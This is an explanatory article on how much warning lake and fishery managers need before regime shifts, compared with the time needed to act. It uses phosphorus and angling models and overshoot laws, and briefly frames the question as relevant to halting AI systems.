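# Warning Lead Time and Intervention Lag: Managed Ecosystems and the Halting of AI Systems

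## What are warning lead time and intervention lag?

Warning lead time is the time between a usable warning that a system is heading for collapse and the moment when collapse becomes unavoidable if nobody acts. Intervention lag is the time people need after the warning to stop whatever is pushing the system toward collapse. Ecologists compare the two because some lakes, fisheries and reefs change abruptly and recover slowly or not at all, so a manager who waits for visible damage may be too late to prevent the collapse. The comparison also matters for artificial intelligence, because a developer or regulator who sees signs of danger in an AI system needs time to decide what to do and then to halt its training or withdraw it from use, and if the signs appear too late, the harm will happen first.

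### One lake, two sources of phosphorus

Lake Mendota, beside Madison, Wisconsin, has received phosphorus from two sources. Phosphorus feeds algae, and too much of it turns a clear lake green, uses up the oxygen in its deep water and kills fish. Some of Mendota's phosphorus came from sewage until engineers diverted the wastewater in the early 1970s. The rest comes off the land. Farms cover nearly 80 percent of the area that drains into the lake, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005), and decades of fertiliser and manure have added more phosphorus to their soil than the crops remove. The small part that rain washes into the lake each year is enough to harm it.

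Once the new sewers exist, an operator can shut a pipe in a day, but can't stop runoff from fields the same way. The lake scientist Stephen Carpenter, whose modelling the university was reporting, warned that Lake Mendota could shift to an extremely degraded state "even if we shut off the phosphorus tomorrow".

Such a change would be a regime shift, which the Regime Shifts Database's *What is a regime shift?* defines as a large, persistent change in the structure and function of a system that people depend on. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that other writers call much the same thing a critical transition or a tipping point. The driver is the outside pressure that pushes the system towards the shift, here the phosphorus reaching the water. The threshold is the level of the driver beyond which the present state cannot persist.

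Managers seldom know the threshold, so they usually can't compare the driver with it directly. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) consider that approach impractical for the climate, and a lake manager usually has the same difficulty. Managers can instead watch an indicator, a measured quantity whose behaviour changes as the threshold comes near.

### Why a steady lake can change abruptly

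A lake stays in its present state because its parts reinforce one another. In a clear shallow lake, rooted plants take up nutrients and hold the mud in place, which keeps the water clear enough for light to reach them. In a green lake, algae shade out the plants. Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up oxygen near the bottom, and mud without oxygen releases phosphorus that feeds more algae. Each loop tends to keep itself going, and the clear-water loop can absorb extra phosphorus for a long time with little visible effect. This is why the benefits people draw from an ecosystem can stay fairly stable while the pressure on it rises, and then drop suddenly. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* describes this pattern for ecosystems generally.

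*Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* models a lake that can be either clear or green at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, depending on its history. As the load grows, a clear lake stays clear until the load passes 3.7, then collapses into the green state. It does not clear again until the load has fallen to 1.3. A manager who lets the load rise just past 3.7 would therefore have to cut it by about two thirds to get the clear water back, which is the main reason for wanting a warning beforehand.

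Ecologists often picture the lake as a ball in a cup. The ball is the lake's present condition, and the cup is the set of feedbacks that return the lake to that condition after a storm or a hot summer. As the driver rises, the cup gets shallower. The ball still sits near the bottom, so the lake looks much as it did, but it takes longer to recover from a disturbance.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that grazing, sinking and flushing remove half of any small excess of algae in a year, while the self-reinforcing loop puts back 10 percent. The excess shrinks by 40 percent a year and halves in about 16 months. If phosphorus then rises until the loop puts back 45 percent, the excess shrinks by only 5 percent a year and takes more than 13 years to halve, although the usual amount of algae may have changed very little. When the loop puts back more than the other processes remove,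 any small excess grows by itself, and the lake has reached its threshold.

This loss of speed is called critical slowing down. A manager could measure it by disturbing the lake and timing its recovery, or infer it from the lake's natural fluctuations. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) explains that when old disturbances linger, the swings in a measured quantity tend to widen (higher variance) and each measurement tends to become more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation). Variance and autocorrelation are the most common indicators in this field.

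Neither is a reliable warning. Recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to a threshold, such as a fall in temperature, and a big enough shock can flip a system that showed no slowing. Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions for trusting the signal. The driver must move slowly and in a consistent direction towards a threshold of the right mathematical kind, the random disturbances must be small and simple, the measurements must be frequent and good, and the system must already be fairly close to the threshold. They add that it is often unclear how to check these conditions in a given case.

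Repeated recovery does not show that a system is safe, either. Scheffer and colleagues describe how Caribbean coral reefs repeatedly recovered from devastating tropical storms, and people considered them highly resilient until a sea urchin disease set off their large-scale collapse in the 1980s. In a well-connected system, neighbouring parts repair local damage until the whole system collapses.

### The parts of the intervention lag

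The intervention lag that follows a warning has three parts. The decision delay, R, is the time before any action starts. The phase-out time, T, is the time people take to bring the driver under control. System inertia, S, is the pressure that continues after the source has been cut, because of stores that built up earlier, such as phosphorus in soil.

Sewage discharge was the main problem in Seattle's Lake Washington. In the 1950s the zoologist W. T. Edmondson and others predicted that the lake's algae would get worse. The Encyclopedia of Puget Sound's *Cleaning up Lake Washington* describes the lake at that time as visibly impaired but not yet seriously deteriorated. A public campaign then led to a new sewage authority in 1958. Between 1963 and 1968 the authority laid more than 100 miles of large sewers, at a cost of $140 million, and ended a discharge that had once reached 20 million gallons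 a day. The lake cleared quickly, with its water transparent to a depth of 30 inches in 1964 and 10 feet in 1968. King County's *Lake Washington story* records a rapid fall in phosphorus after the last lakeshore sewage plant closed. A leading researcher judged the lake fully recovered from sewage by the early 1970s, according to a later King County account.

So S was short in Lake Washington, but R and T were not. Even if an operator can shut a pipe in a day, replacing it may take a decade. Construction of the sewers began five years after the authority was founded and took another five years.

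The stores matter far more in Mendota. More recent modelling, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) described for general readers, found that the water gets noticeably clearer soon after the phosphorus load falls, but progress then stalls. Heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved zones can last for decades or more than a century, even under the most aggressive cuts. That is a recovery time, which differs from S, but old phosphorus is a main cause of both.

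Du Plessis and colleagues similarly divide the time for climate tipping points into a delay for reaching a decision and a second delay before the action starts to take effect. Both belong to R here, provided the driver keeps rising unchecked during them.

### A rule for the shortest useful warning

To work out how long the lead time must be, suppose the driver rises by the same amount, g, every year. With a lead time of L years, the driver would reach the threshold L years after the warning if nobody acted, so its distance from the threshold at the time of the warning is g × L.

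Managers wait R years, and the driver rises by g × R. They then bring its growth down evenly from g to zero over T years. The average growth during that phase is half of g, so the driver rises by a further g × T/2 and stops. It stays at or below the threshold if the two rises together are no larger than the distance that was left:

g × R + g × T/2 ≤ g × L

Dividing by g gives

**L ≥ R + T/2**

With a decision delay of 2 years and a phase-out of 10, the intervention lag is 12 years, but the minimum warning lead time is 2 + 5 = 7 years. A lead time shorter than the lag can be enough because the driver slows down during the phase-out.

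If the warning comes 6 years ahead instead, the driver crosses the threshold about seven and a half years after the warning, when the programme is on schedule and more than half complete. The programme has delayed the crossing by only a year and a half. Under the rule, cutting a year from the decision delay lowers the required lead time by a full year, twice as much as cutting a year from the phase-out.

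Inertia adds to the requirement year for year. Suppose phosphorus takes S years on average to travel from the farm's soil into the lake, and that its use on the land has been growing steadily for a long time. On the day of the warning, S years of growth have already happened on the fields and have not yet reached the water. Nothing the managers do at the source can call that growth back, so the driver will rise by an extra g × S, and the rule becomes

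**L ≥ R + T/2 + S**

In the example, an S of 5 years raises the required warning from 7 years to 12, and an S of 20 raises it to 27. With an S of 20, managers would still need 20 years of warning even if they decided at once and stopped the growth at the source overnight. Carpenter's remark about shutting off the phosphorus tomorrow describes the same situation. R and T are zero, but the shift may still come because L is already smaller than S.

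If we date the Lake Washington warning to 1958, R and T are five years each, which gives a requirement of about seven and a half years. This figure is rough because scientists had raised the alarm before 1958, which would make R longer, and because the sewers removed the discharge entirely instead of just stopping its growth, which would make the requirement shorter.

### What the rule assumes

The rule is an illustration and should not be used for planning as it stands. It holds only if the driver grows steadily, the phase-out is even, and managers stop the driver's growth without reversing it. If growth is speeding up, a lead time calculated from this year's rate will be an overestimate. If the phase-out is uneven, the required lead time ranges from little more than R when the big cuts come first to nearly R + T when all the cuts come in the final years. If managers reverse the driver,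 so that by the end of the phase-out it is falling as fast as it once rose, the requirement drops to R + T/4, or four and a half years in the example without inertia.

A further assumption is that somebody knows L. A forecaster can at best say that the system will cross its threshold within some period, such as the next 20 years. Du Plessis and colleagues distinguish this forecast horizon from the lead time itself. A 20-year warning would still be correct if the system crossed its threshold in year 3.

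The warning may also be wrong. If acting cost nothing, managers would act at once and need no warning, as the same paper points out. Because acting is usually expensive, managers have reason to wait for firmer evidence, and every year they wait adds to R.

Finally, the rule puts the shift exactly at a fixed threshold. A storm or a disease can tip a weakened system earlier, and some systems shift without crossing any threshold because the driver changes too fast for them to follow. A system may also shift some time after the driver crosses the threshold, and if people bring the driver back soon enough, the shift does not happen. This is a safe overshoot, and whether managers can count on one depends largely on how quickly they can reverse the driver. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* summarises a fishery model in which managers who could change the driver rapidly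 could wait until the shift was already under way, while those who could change it only gradually had to start well before.

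## When can a fishery manager wait until the collapse has begun?

The fishery model that the Stockholm Resilience Centre summarised comes from a 2009 study by Biggs, Carpenter and Brock. They asked whether a rise in variance or autocorrelation would appear early enough for managers to prevent a regime shift.

### Two ways to lose a sport fishery

The model represents the sport fishery of northern Wisconsin, a region with many lakes where fishing is a large part of the economy. Adult predatory fish, which anglers want to catch, eat smaller fish and keep their numbers down. The smaller fish suppress the predators' young. While adults are plentiful, small fish are scarce, so enough young predators survive to replace the adults that die. If the adults become scarce, the small fish multiply, fewer young predators grow up, and the adults become scarcer still. Each state of the lake maintains itself,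 so a temporary loss of predators can become a lasting one.

Biologists have found the same feedback in real ecosystems. On the Swedish coast of the Baltic Sea, pike and perch eat the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. *Predation and spatial connectivity interact to shape ecosystem resilience* describes shallow bays where either the predators or the stickleback tend to dominate almost completely. Large numbers of pike and perch keep the stickleback population down, but where these predators are scarce, the stickleback eat pike and perch eggs and larvae.

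Biggs, Carpenter and Brock modelled two drivers of the fishery's collapse. Angling removes adult predators directly, while shoreline development works more slowly by reducing the dead wood in the water. People who build houses beside a lake tend to clear trees that would otherwise fall in and give fish shelter and food. Carpenter likened this habitat to "a room with a refrigerator" in *Study: Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement of the results (Devitt 2009).

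An agency can tighten catch limits quickly, at least on paper. It can also ban further shoreline clearing, but that does not put wood back into the lake. People have to plant trees or let them return, and the trees then have to grow, age and fall.

### How late action could start

Managers in the model could still act on angling after the shift had begun, but they had to act on shoreline development well before it. Environmental Research Web (2009), a news service, reported that cutting the harvest could still prevent a permanent change 10 years into the shift, while habitat restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. These are a journalist's figures for one model, and they are better read as a rough scale than as a deadline for any real lake.

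A decision delay matters more for angling than for habitat. If an agency needs four years to agree on what to do, the warning has to arrive by the sixth year of the shift for angling, and 49 years before the shift begins for habitat. Four years is a large part of the time available to act on angling, but it adds little to the lead time for habitat, where the trees account for most of the delay.

The 45 years include both of the slower parts of the intervention lag. Restoration takes time to spread along a shore (phase-out time), and the lake keeps losing the benefit of wood that earlier owners removed (system inertia). The 45 years start at the onset of the shift, which may come somewhat after the driver crosses its threshold, so they do not exactly match the lead time L defined earlier.

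### When the indicators rose

Large increases in the indicators appeared only once a regime shift had begun. In an angling-driven collapse, managers can still use this late warning if they respond almost at once. In a habitat-driven collapse, the warning comes roughly 45 years too late for restoration to work, if Environmental Research Web's figure is right.

Carpenter was more hopeful about detection when speaking to Devitt, saying that in both cases signs of potential harm are detectable before the lake ecosystem breaks down. This fits the published finding if the early changes are small and the large ones come late. A researcher who has run the model and knows when the collapse occurs can probably recognize a small rise in variance as a warning, but a manager with one noisy record from one lake would find it much harder to distinguish that rise from an ordinary run of odd years. Carpenter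 did not think earlier detection would save the fishery from habitat loss. "In that case, you have to start over," Carpenter said, because the trees grow too slowly.

Carpenter recommended much more monitoring, such as daily chlorophyll measurements to track algae in a lake. More frequent data could help managers recognise a change sooner. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary gives equal weight to the speed of policy and advises against trial-and-error management that waits for evidence of damage. Biggs described "a discrete window for policy action", after which nobody can avert the shift.

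### The spectral density ratio

Even when an indicator rises, a manager has no established level at which to act. If variance has gone up by 30 percent, the lake may be close to its threshold, or a stormy decade may have caused the rise. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock therefore suggested that researchers look for critical indicator levels at which managers would act, instead of looking for any change in the indicator. Ideally, such a level would correspond to a switch between attractors, which are the conditions, or repeating cycles of conditions, towards which an ecosystem settles. They proposed a new indicator for this purpose, the spectral density ratio.

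Spectral density describes how much of a record's variation comes from slow swings and how much from fast ones. In a lake that recovers quickly, the effect of each disturbance soon fades, so the slow swings are no larger than the fast ones. As recovery slows, the effects of disturbances accumulate over several years and the slow swings grow. The ratio of slow to fast variation therefore increases as a lake loses its ability to recover.

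A simple record makes this concrete. Suppose that each year's fish count departs from its usual value by a fraction φ of last year's departure, plus a random shock. For such a record, the spectral density at the slowest frequency divided by that at the fastest is

((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))²

If nothing carries over from year to year, φ is 0 and the ratio is 1. If half of each departure carries over, the ratio is 9, and if 80 percent does, it is 81. The size of the shocks cancels out of the ratio, whereas doubling the variance of the shocks doubles the variance of the count, even when the lake is no nearer its threshold. The ratio is therefore a better candidate than the variance for an alarm level that managers could set in advance.

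The ratio still depends on the kind of shocks the lake receives. A run of multi-year droughts would add slow swings and raise the ratio even if the lake had lost no resilience. Estimating slow variation also takes a long record, because 20 annual counts contain very few swings that last a decade.

### Why a lake can cross its threshold and come back

A model much simpler than the fishery one explains why late action can work when the driver is fast. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how far and for how long a driver can exceed its threshold without causing a shift. Their law concerns a fold bifurcation, a threshold where a stable state and the edge of its safe region meet and disappear. In the ball-and-cup picture, the bottom of the cup rises and its rim sinks until the two are level.

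The simplest equation with such a threshold is

dx/dt = x² + m(t)

Here x is the condition of the system, with higher values closer to collapse, and m is the driver minus its threshold. When m is −1, x has two resting points, one at −1 and one at +1, which is the rim of the cup. If x starts below +1 it returns to −1, but if it starts above +1 it keeps rising. When m reaches 0, the two resting points merge at 0. When m is positive, there is no resting point, and x rises until the system collapses.

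However, the rise can be slow if m is small, because x² is also tiny near x = 0. With m fixed at 0.01, x takes about 31 units of time to travel from far below zero to far above it, compared with about 3 when m is fixed at 1.

Suppose managers act when x has reached 0.5. The two resting points have already merged, and the system is heading for collapse. If managers can immediately cut the driver to m = −1, the rim reappears at +1, and the system recovers because x is still inside it. If they can only cut the driver to m = −0.16, the rim reappears at 0.4, which x has already passed, and the collapse continues. A manager who controls angling may be able to make the large, immediate cut, but one who is waiting for trees cannot, and x keeps rising in the meantime.

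Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Predicting climate tipping points*, expect deliberate interventions in the climate to be most effective and also most dangerous near a tipping point, because the system is then most easily disturbed. In a fishery, the same sensitivity makes a prompt cut in fishing more effective, but a drought or disease at that moment would also do more harm than usual.

### The inverse-square law

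To find the limit, let the driver rise to a smooth peak and fall again along a parabola:

m(t) = h − a t²

Time is zero at the peak, h is the peak excess over the threshold, and a measures how sharply the driver turns around. The driver is above the threshold for as long as a t² is less than h. That gives a total time w above the threshold, with

w = 2√(h/a), or a = 4h/w²

Substituting a straight line, x = ct, into the equation gives c on the left side and c²t² + h − a t² on the right. The two sides agree at every moment only if c² = a and h = c, so when the peak excess is exactly √a, the line x = √a × t is a solution. This line, the borderline between recovery and collapse, runs along the stable resting point long before the peak and along the rim long after it.

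If h is smaller than √a, a system that has been following its stable resting point starts just below the line. It stays there, on the safe side, because anywhere on the line x rises at the rate h, while the line rises at the faster rate √a. The system then settles back as the driver falls. If h is larger than √a, the system climbs faster than the line and runs away.

Recovery therefore requires h ≤ √a, or h² ≤ a. Replacing a by 4h/w² gives h² ≤ 4h/w², and so

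**h × w² ≤ 4**

with 4 as the borderline itself. A driver that spends 2 units of time above the threshold may exceed it by up to 1. If it spends 4 units of time there, the tolerable excess is 4/16, or 0.25. Doubling the time cuts the excess to a quarter, and doubling it again, to 8 units, leaves only a sixteenth.

Ritchie and colleagues checked their law on a model of the Indian summer monsoon. The driver was the share of sunlight reflected over the subcontinent, which is now about 0.47 and has a threshold near 0.53 in the model. When the share peaked 0.02 above the threshold and stayed above it for 11 of the model's time units, the monsoon weakened and then recovered. When the share peaked 0.03 above the threshold and stayed above it for 13.3 units, the monsoon shut down. The borderline case peaked about 0.027 above the threshold and stayed above it for 12.7 units. The overshoots that led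 to recovery and shutdown were fairly similar, so anyone relying on recovery after an overshoot would need to know the threshold quite precisely.

### What the law would mean for a catch limit

For a real system the law needs one more quantity, which Ritchie and colleagues call d. It is the square of the recovery rate divided by the driver's distance below the threshold, measured close to the threshold. The general condition is

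d × h × w² ≤ 16

In the simple equation, d is 4, which gives the same limit of 4. In a real system, an observer can estimate the recovery rate roughly by subtracting the autocorrelation between successive measurements from 1, then dividing the result by the time between them. Autocorrelation can therefore help estimate how much overshoot is safe, as well as serve as a warning.

In an invented example, anglers catch 20 percent of a fishery's adult predators each year, the threshold is 30 percent, and annual counts have an autocorrelation of 0.6. The recovery rate is about 0.4 a year, the distance to the threshold is 10 percentage points, and d is 0.4²/10 = 0.016. The limit on h × w² is then 16/0.016 = 1,000. A catch that stays above the threshold for 20 years can peak at most 2.5 points above it, and one that stays above for 40 years can peak at most about 0.6 points above it.

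These limits are sensitive to errors. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, the limit would drop from 1,000 to 640. A mistake about the threshold matters even more. Suppose managers believe the threshold is 30 percent when it is really 28. They let the catch peak at 32 percent and expect it to stay above 30 percent for 20 years. They calculate 2 × 20² = 800 and think they are safe. But the peak is 4 points above the true threshold, the catch stays above that threshold for more than 20 years, and the true limit is 800. The true product is more than 4 × 20² = 1,600, so the fishery collapses.

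The law also changes the rule for the shortest useful warning. Suppose the driver grows by g a year, and managers turn it around evenly over T years until it is falling as fast as it once rose. If they must never cross the threshold, they need a lead time of R + T/4. If a safe overshoot is acceptable, and the time above the threshold falls within the turn, the requirement becomes

**L ≥ R + T/4 − 2/√(d × g × T)**

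The last term converts the largest safe excess into years by dividing it by the driver's yearly growth. Suppose the catch in the invented fishery grows by one point a year and managers decide without delay. If the turn takes 16 years, the last term is about 4 years and cancels T/4, so they can start on the day the catch crosses the threshold. If the turn is quicker, they can start even later. Slower turns require an earlier start, and the overshoot gains managers less time. If the turn takes 40 years, they gain only 2.5 years and must start 7.5 years before the crossing. If it takes 80 years, they gain less than 2 years and must start about 18 years before.

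### Larger overshoots and linked systems

The inverse-square law holds for small excesses and slow changes. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the excess is large, in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (another name for folds). The safe time falls as one over the square root of the excess, as the older law predicts, until the excess is about as large as the driver's usual distance below the threshold. Beyond that, the safe time falls faster. If the driver leaves its usual level only for a limited period, the safe time eventually becomes inversely proportional to the excess, so doubling the excess halves the safe time. Drivers that return more gradually follow laws in between.

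In their simplest case, the driver jumps above the threshold, stays at one level and drops back. The longest safe stay is 5.14 in their units when the excess is a fifth of the usual distance below the threshold, and 0.376 when it is five times that distance. The safe time therefore shrinks nearly 14-fold as the excess grows 25-fold, compared with a fivefold reduction under the older law. In the invented fishery, a catch 10 points above the threshold would be safe for 10 years under the older law. That excess equals the original distance below the threshold, so managers should not count on the full 10 years.

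Another complication arises when one system drives another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) examines how a slow system can temporarily push a fast one past its threshold. In the paper's first examples, the slow system is itself tipping and passes through a range where it puts the most pressure on the fast one. With weak coupling, the fast system never reaches its threshold. With somewhat stronger coupling, it crosses it and returns, and with stronger coupling still, it collapses.

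Sinet and colleagues' criterion depends on how strongly the two systems are coupled and how much their speeds differ. When the pressure on the fast system depends on the slow system's condition rather than its rate of change, making the slow system half as fast halves the excess that the fast one can tolerate, because the push has the same shape but lasts longer. They applied the criterion to simple models of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, linked either to the Amazon rainforest or to the Greenland Ice Sheet. Shoreline trees and lake fish have a similar one-way link, since the slow-growing forest supplies habitat for a faster food web, but the climate numbers can't be assumed to hold for a lake.

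### How much depends on the model

The order of the two fishery results is probably robust. Any system with a fold will tolerate a brief overshoot better than a long one, and managers can keep an overshoot brief if they can reverse its driver quickly. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock also designed their model to represent features shared by a broad class of regime shifts. The figures of 10 and 45 years have much less support outside the model, because they depend on how fast fish decline and habitat returns in the model.

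A manager can act 10 years into a collapse only if the collapse takes longer than 10 years. Thompson and Sieber reproduce estimates that a monsoon could change in about a year, while the Greenland Ice Sheet would take more than 300 years. Ecosystems vary too. *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* finds that there is comparatively little time to divert small ecosystems from collapse, and recommends preparing contingency plans for them. Many Wisconsin lakes are small, so a manager there would need local evidence before assuming there is a decade to act.

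Whether managers face a deadline also depends on the type of threshold. Thompson and Sieber distinguish folds from what they call safe bifurcations, in which a system changes gradually and retraces its path when the driver reverses. If a fishery behaved this way, managers could undo the damage at any time by reducing the catch, so they would have no deadline. The fishery model has a deadline because its small fish keep suppressing young predators after the original pressure has eased.

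Random disturbances make the deadline less definite. In Ritchie and colleagues' calculations with noise, a system can tip even if the driver never reaches the threshold. The faster the driver reverses relative to the strength of the noise, the closer the result is to the noise-free law. If the driver stays near the threshold long enough, tipping becomes almost certain. Delay is therefore more dangerous than the noise-free law suggests, and a manager who uses all of the calculated overshoot would have no protection against a bad year.

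Evolution can also cause a regime shift earlier. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, shows that rapid environmental change can cause a shift before the driver reaches its threshold, because populations adapt and change in size at different speeds. Populations with high trait variation adapt faster and are less vulnerable. The overshoot law assumes a slowly changing driver, so managers cannot rely on it to avoid this kind of shift.

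The fishery study also treats angling and habitat loss as alternatives, although both can affect the same lake. If clearing the shore has already reduced the survival of young predators, the lake can probably sustain less fishing, and a catch that was once below the threshold may now exceed it. Managers would then have to compensate for a slow loss of habitat with a quick cut in angling, and they might have to keep the cut in place until the trees return.

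Cod in the western Baltic are a similar case. According to *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, the stock passed a tipping point in the early 2000s because fishing had removed too many breeding adults, and climate change now helps to keep it unproductive. Governments can reduce fishing within a few years, but they cannot cool the sea that quickly. Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues (2023), in *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management*, likewise note that European fish stocks may fail to recover even when the law provides for measures to rebuild them. For a stock in this position, how quickly managers can cut the catch no longer determines how long they can safely wait, because recovery also depends on warming, which takes longer to reverse.

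## How many years of warning does a lake manager need?

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock compared a fast driver with a slow one in a fishery. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, made a similar comparison for phosphorus in a lake. They worked out how many years of warning managers would need before a shift, and tested whether six indicators could give that much warning. They started from a model that Carpenter and Brock published in 2006, in which phosphorus from farmland turns a clear lake green. To this they added an industrial plant that discharges phosphorus directly into the water, a source that managers can shut off quickly.

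### Three stores of phosphorus

The model follows the phosphorus in the soil (U), in the lake water (X) and in the sediment on the lake bed (M), all in grams per square metre of lake. Without random variation, the three stores change as follows:

dU/dt = Fa − cU

dX/dt = Fi + cU − (s + h)X + rM × R(X)

dM/dt = sX − bM − rM × R(X)

Fa is the phosphorus that farming adds to the soil each year, after subtracting what the harvest removes, and Fi is the industrial discharge. Rain carries a fraction c of the soil's store into the lake each year. Phosphorus leaves the water by settling (s) or flowing out (h), and a small fraction b of the sediment's store ends up buried too deep to return. The last term is recycling, in which the sediment releases phosphorus back into the water. Its strength depends on how much phosphorus the water already holds:

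R(X) = X^q / (m^q + X^q)

With m at 2.4 grams and q at 8, this function is almost a switch. Recycling runs at 0.4 percent of its maximum rate when the water holds 1.2 grams of phosphorus, at half the maximum at 2.4 grams, and at more than 99 percent at 4.8 grams. Recycling adds phosphorus to the water, which speeds up recycling, and this loop turns the lake green. Contamin and Ellison counted a regime shift once the average phosphorus in the water passed 2.4 grams.

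The long-run effect of a steady total input F follows from setting all three rates of change to zero. The sediment equation gives M = sX / (b + r × R(X)), and putting that into the water equation gives

F = X × (h + s × b / (b + r × R(X)))

The estimated parameter values for Lake Mendota are 0.15 a year for h, 0.7 for s, 0.001 for b and 0.019 for r. The bracket is then 0.85 without recycling and 0.185 with recycling at full strength. An input of 0.8 grams a year can therefore maintain either a clear lake with about 0.95 grams in its water or a green one with about 4.3 grams. The threshold is an input of about 1.0 grams a year, above which no clear state satisfies the equation.

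The lake turns green some decades after the input passes that level, because the sediment fills slowly. In the simulations, Contamin and Ellison raised the inputs steadily for 300 years. In one set of runs, the industrial discharge rose from 0 to 1.2 grams a year while farm additions stayed at 0.3. In the other, there was no discharge and farm additions rose from 0.3 to 10 grams, compared with a published estimate of 14.6 for the real Mendota watershed. In both cases the lake shifted between years 225 and 275, when the water was receiving well over 1 gram a year. Contamin and Ellison measured warning times back from the shift, so their figures, unlike the lead time L, include some decades of overshoot.

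### Why a ban on fertiliser works so slowly

The soil is by far the slowest part of the system to respond to managers. The transfer coefficient c is 0.00115, so the soil loses about a tenth of one percent of its phosphorus to the lake each year. If farmers stopped adding phosphorus altogether, half of the store would remain after 600 years. A complete ban would stop the flow into the lake from growing, but because the flow is proportional to the store, it would still be at 96 percent of its old level 35 years later.

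When Contamin and Ellison cut the industrial discharge to zero after the shift, the lake cleared fairly quickly. When they cut farm additions to zero, it stayed green much longer because the soil kept releasing stored phosphorus.

More detailed modelling of the same area supports the importance of this store. In *The Influence of Legacy P on Lake Water Quality*, Motew, Chen and colleagues simulated Lake Mendota's watershed with five different amounts of old phosphorus in its soils and stream channels, under the same historical climate. With the smallest store, 35 percent less phosphorus reached the lake each year, and the lake's summer phosphorus concentration was 25 percent lower. Heavy rain also did more harm to water quality when the store was large.

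### How much warning prevention required

Contamin and Ellison simulated three ways managers might respond. Each combines a decision delay, a phase-out time and a share of the input that managers cannot eliminate.

| Response | Decision delay | Phase-out time | Input that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 years | 50 years | 50% |
| Intermediate | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| Rapid | none | 2 years | none |

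They restarted the simulation with one of these responses in place, first in the year of the shift, then one year earlier, then two, and so on, to see how early managers had to start. They ran each combination 200 times.

For industrial discharge, even the slow response prevented the shift if it started 30 years ahead. The input was already above the threshold of about 1 gram a year when the response started, so this was a safe overshoot.

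For farm phosphorus, the rapid response had to start at least 35 years before the shift and the slow one at least 70. The rule R + T/2 from the first section would have required only one year for the rapid response, so the soil accounts for almost all of the 35 years. In the runs with farm phosphorus alone, the shift came at about year 245. According to the equations, the flow from the soil was about 1.3 grams by then, up from just over 1.0 gram 35 years earlier. Since a ban barely changes the flow, managers have to impose it before the flow is much more than the lake can tolerate.

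The 70 years for the slow response may be too few. At that point in the equations, farming adds about 6 grams a year and less than 1 gram washes out, so the soil still gains more than it loses even after managers halve the additions.

### What the six indicators measured

Contamin and Ellison assumed that a real manager would not know the recycling function. The manager would measure the inputs and the phosphorus in the water, and would refit a simple model each year. In that model, the water gains a constant amount of phosphorus, a0, plus the known inputs, and loses a fixed fraction, a1, of the phosphorus it holds.

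The first indicator was the constant a0, which should jump when recycling begins, because no other term in the simple model can account for an unexplained source of phosphorus. Two more were standard deviations of the phosphorus in the water during a summer, one taken around the lake model's summer average and the other around the simple model's prediction. The phosphorus concentration itself served as a control, to show whether the statistics were any better than monitoring the concentration alone.

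The remaining two performed best. One was a detrended standard deviation. Each year's phosphorus from the soil enters the model lake in one pulse before summer, and the concentration then drifts as the lake adjusts. A wet year produces a large drift, which inflates an ordinary standard deviation even without recycling. Contamin and Ellison therefore fitted a straight line through each summer's 36 values and measured only the scatter around that line.

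The other was a spectral signal they called SPEC. They split the same 36 values into fluctuations of different speeds and recorded the strength of the strongest one. Wind stirs the lake at irregular intervals, so recycling comes in bursts that leave short spikes of phosphorus in the water. A summer without recycling has a smoother record and a lower SPEC value.

Unlike the spectral density ratio from the fishery study, SPEC depends on knowing that recycling in lakes happens in bursts. Contamin and Ellison did not expect it to work in every system. They suggested looking at fast fluctuations when the new process is fast, as in a lake, and at slow fluctuations when the process is slow, as in ocean circulation.

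The first test compared the largest year-to-year jump in each indicator after recycling had begun with the largest jump in an equally long period before. SPEC and the detrended standard deviation still showed some signal 30 years before a shift driven by farm phosphorus, while a0 showed none at any stage. The effect of random variation depended on its source. Without gusts of wind, there were no bursts of recycling to detect, and every indicator did badly. Differences between wet and dry years weakened most indicators but had less effect on the best two. Irregular inflow within a summer weakened all six because it looks much like recycling.

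### When to sound the alarm

A manager also needs a rule for deciding that a jump in an indicator is large enough to act on. Contamin and Ellison kept a running list of the last 20 jumps and sounded the alarm when a new one exceeded

mean of the last 20 jumps + FAC × their standard deviation

FAC sets the alarm's sensitivity. If the last 20 jumps averaged 3 units with a standard deviation of 1, a FAC of 2 would set off the alarm at 5 units and a FAC of 10 at 13. A lower FAC gives earlier warnings but more false ones. A jump that does not set off the alarm joins the list of 20, and the oldest jump drops out. One drawback is that jumps that grow gradually also raise the alarm threshold.

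They ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings and sorted the alarms into three groups. An alarm was too early if it came before recycling had reached one ten-thousandth of its maximum, and too late if it left managers less time than they needed. Any other alarm was good. The error score was

Error = percentage too early + 5 × percentage too late

A late alarm adds five times as much to the score as an early one because a green lake is usually worse than an unnecessary precaution. Contamin and Ellison chose the factor of 5 arbitrarily and reported that other weights would not change the overall pattern. They treated a score under 30 as fairly low, which means that fewer than 6 percent of alarms are late. If 10 percent are early and 4 percent late, the score is exactly 30.

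As the required warning time increased, more alarms came too late. Scores for SPEC and the detrended standard deviation stayed under 30 only up to about 5 years before the shift when farm phosphorus was rising, but up to 40 years before it when industrial discharge was rising.

| Source of phosphorus | Warning needed | Warning available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial discharge | 30 years (slow response) | up to 40 years | 10 years to spare |
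| Farm soil | 35 years (rapid response) | about 5 years | 30 years short |
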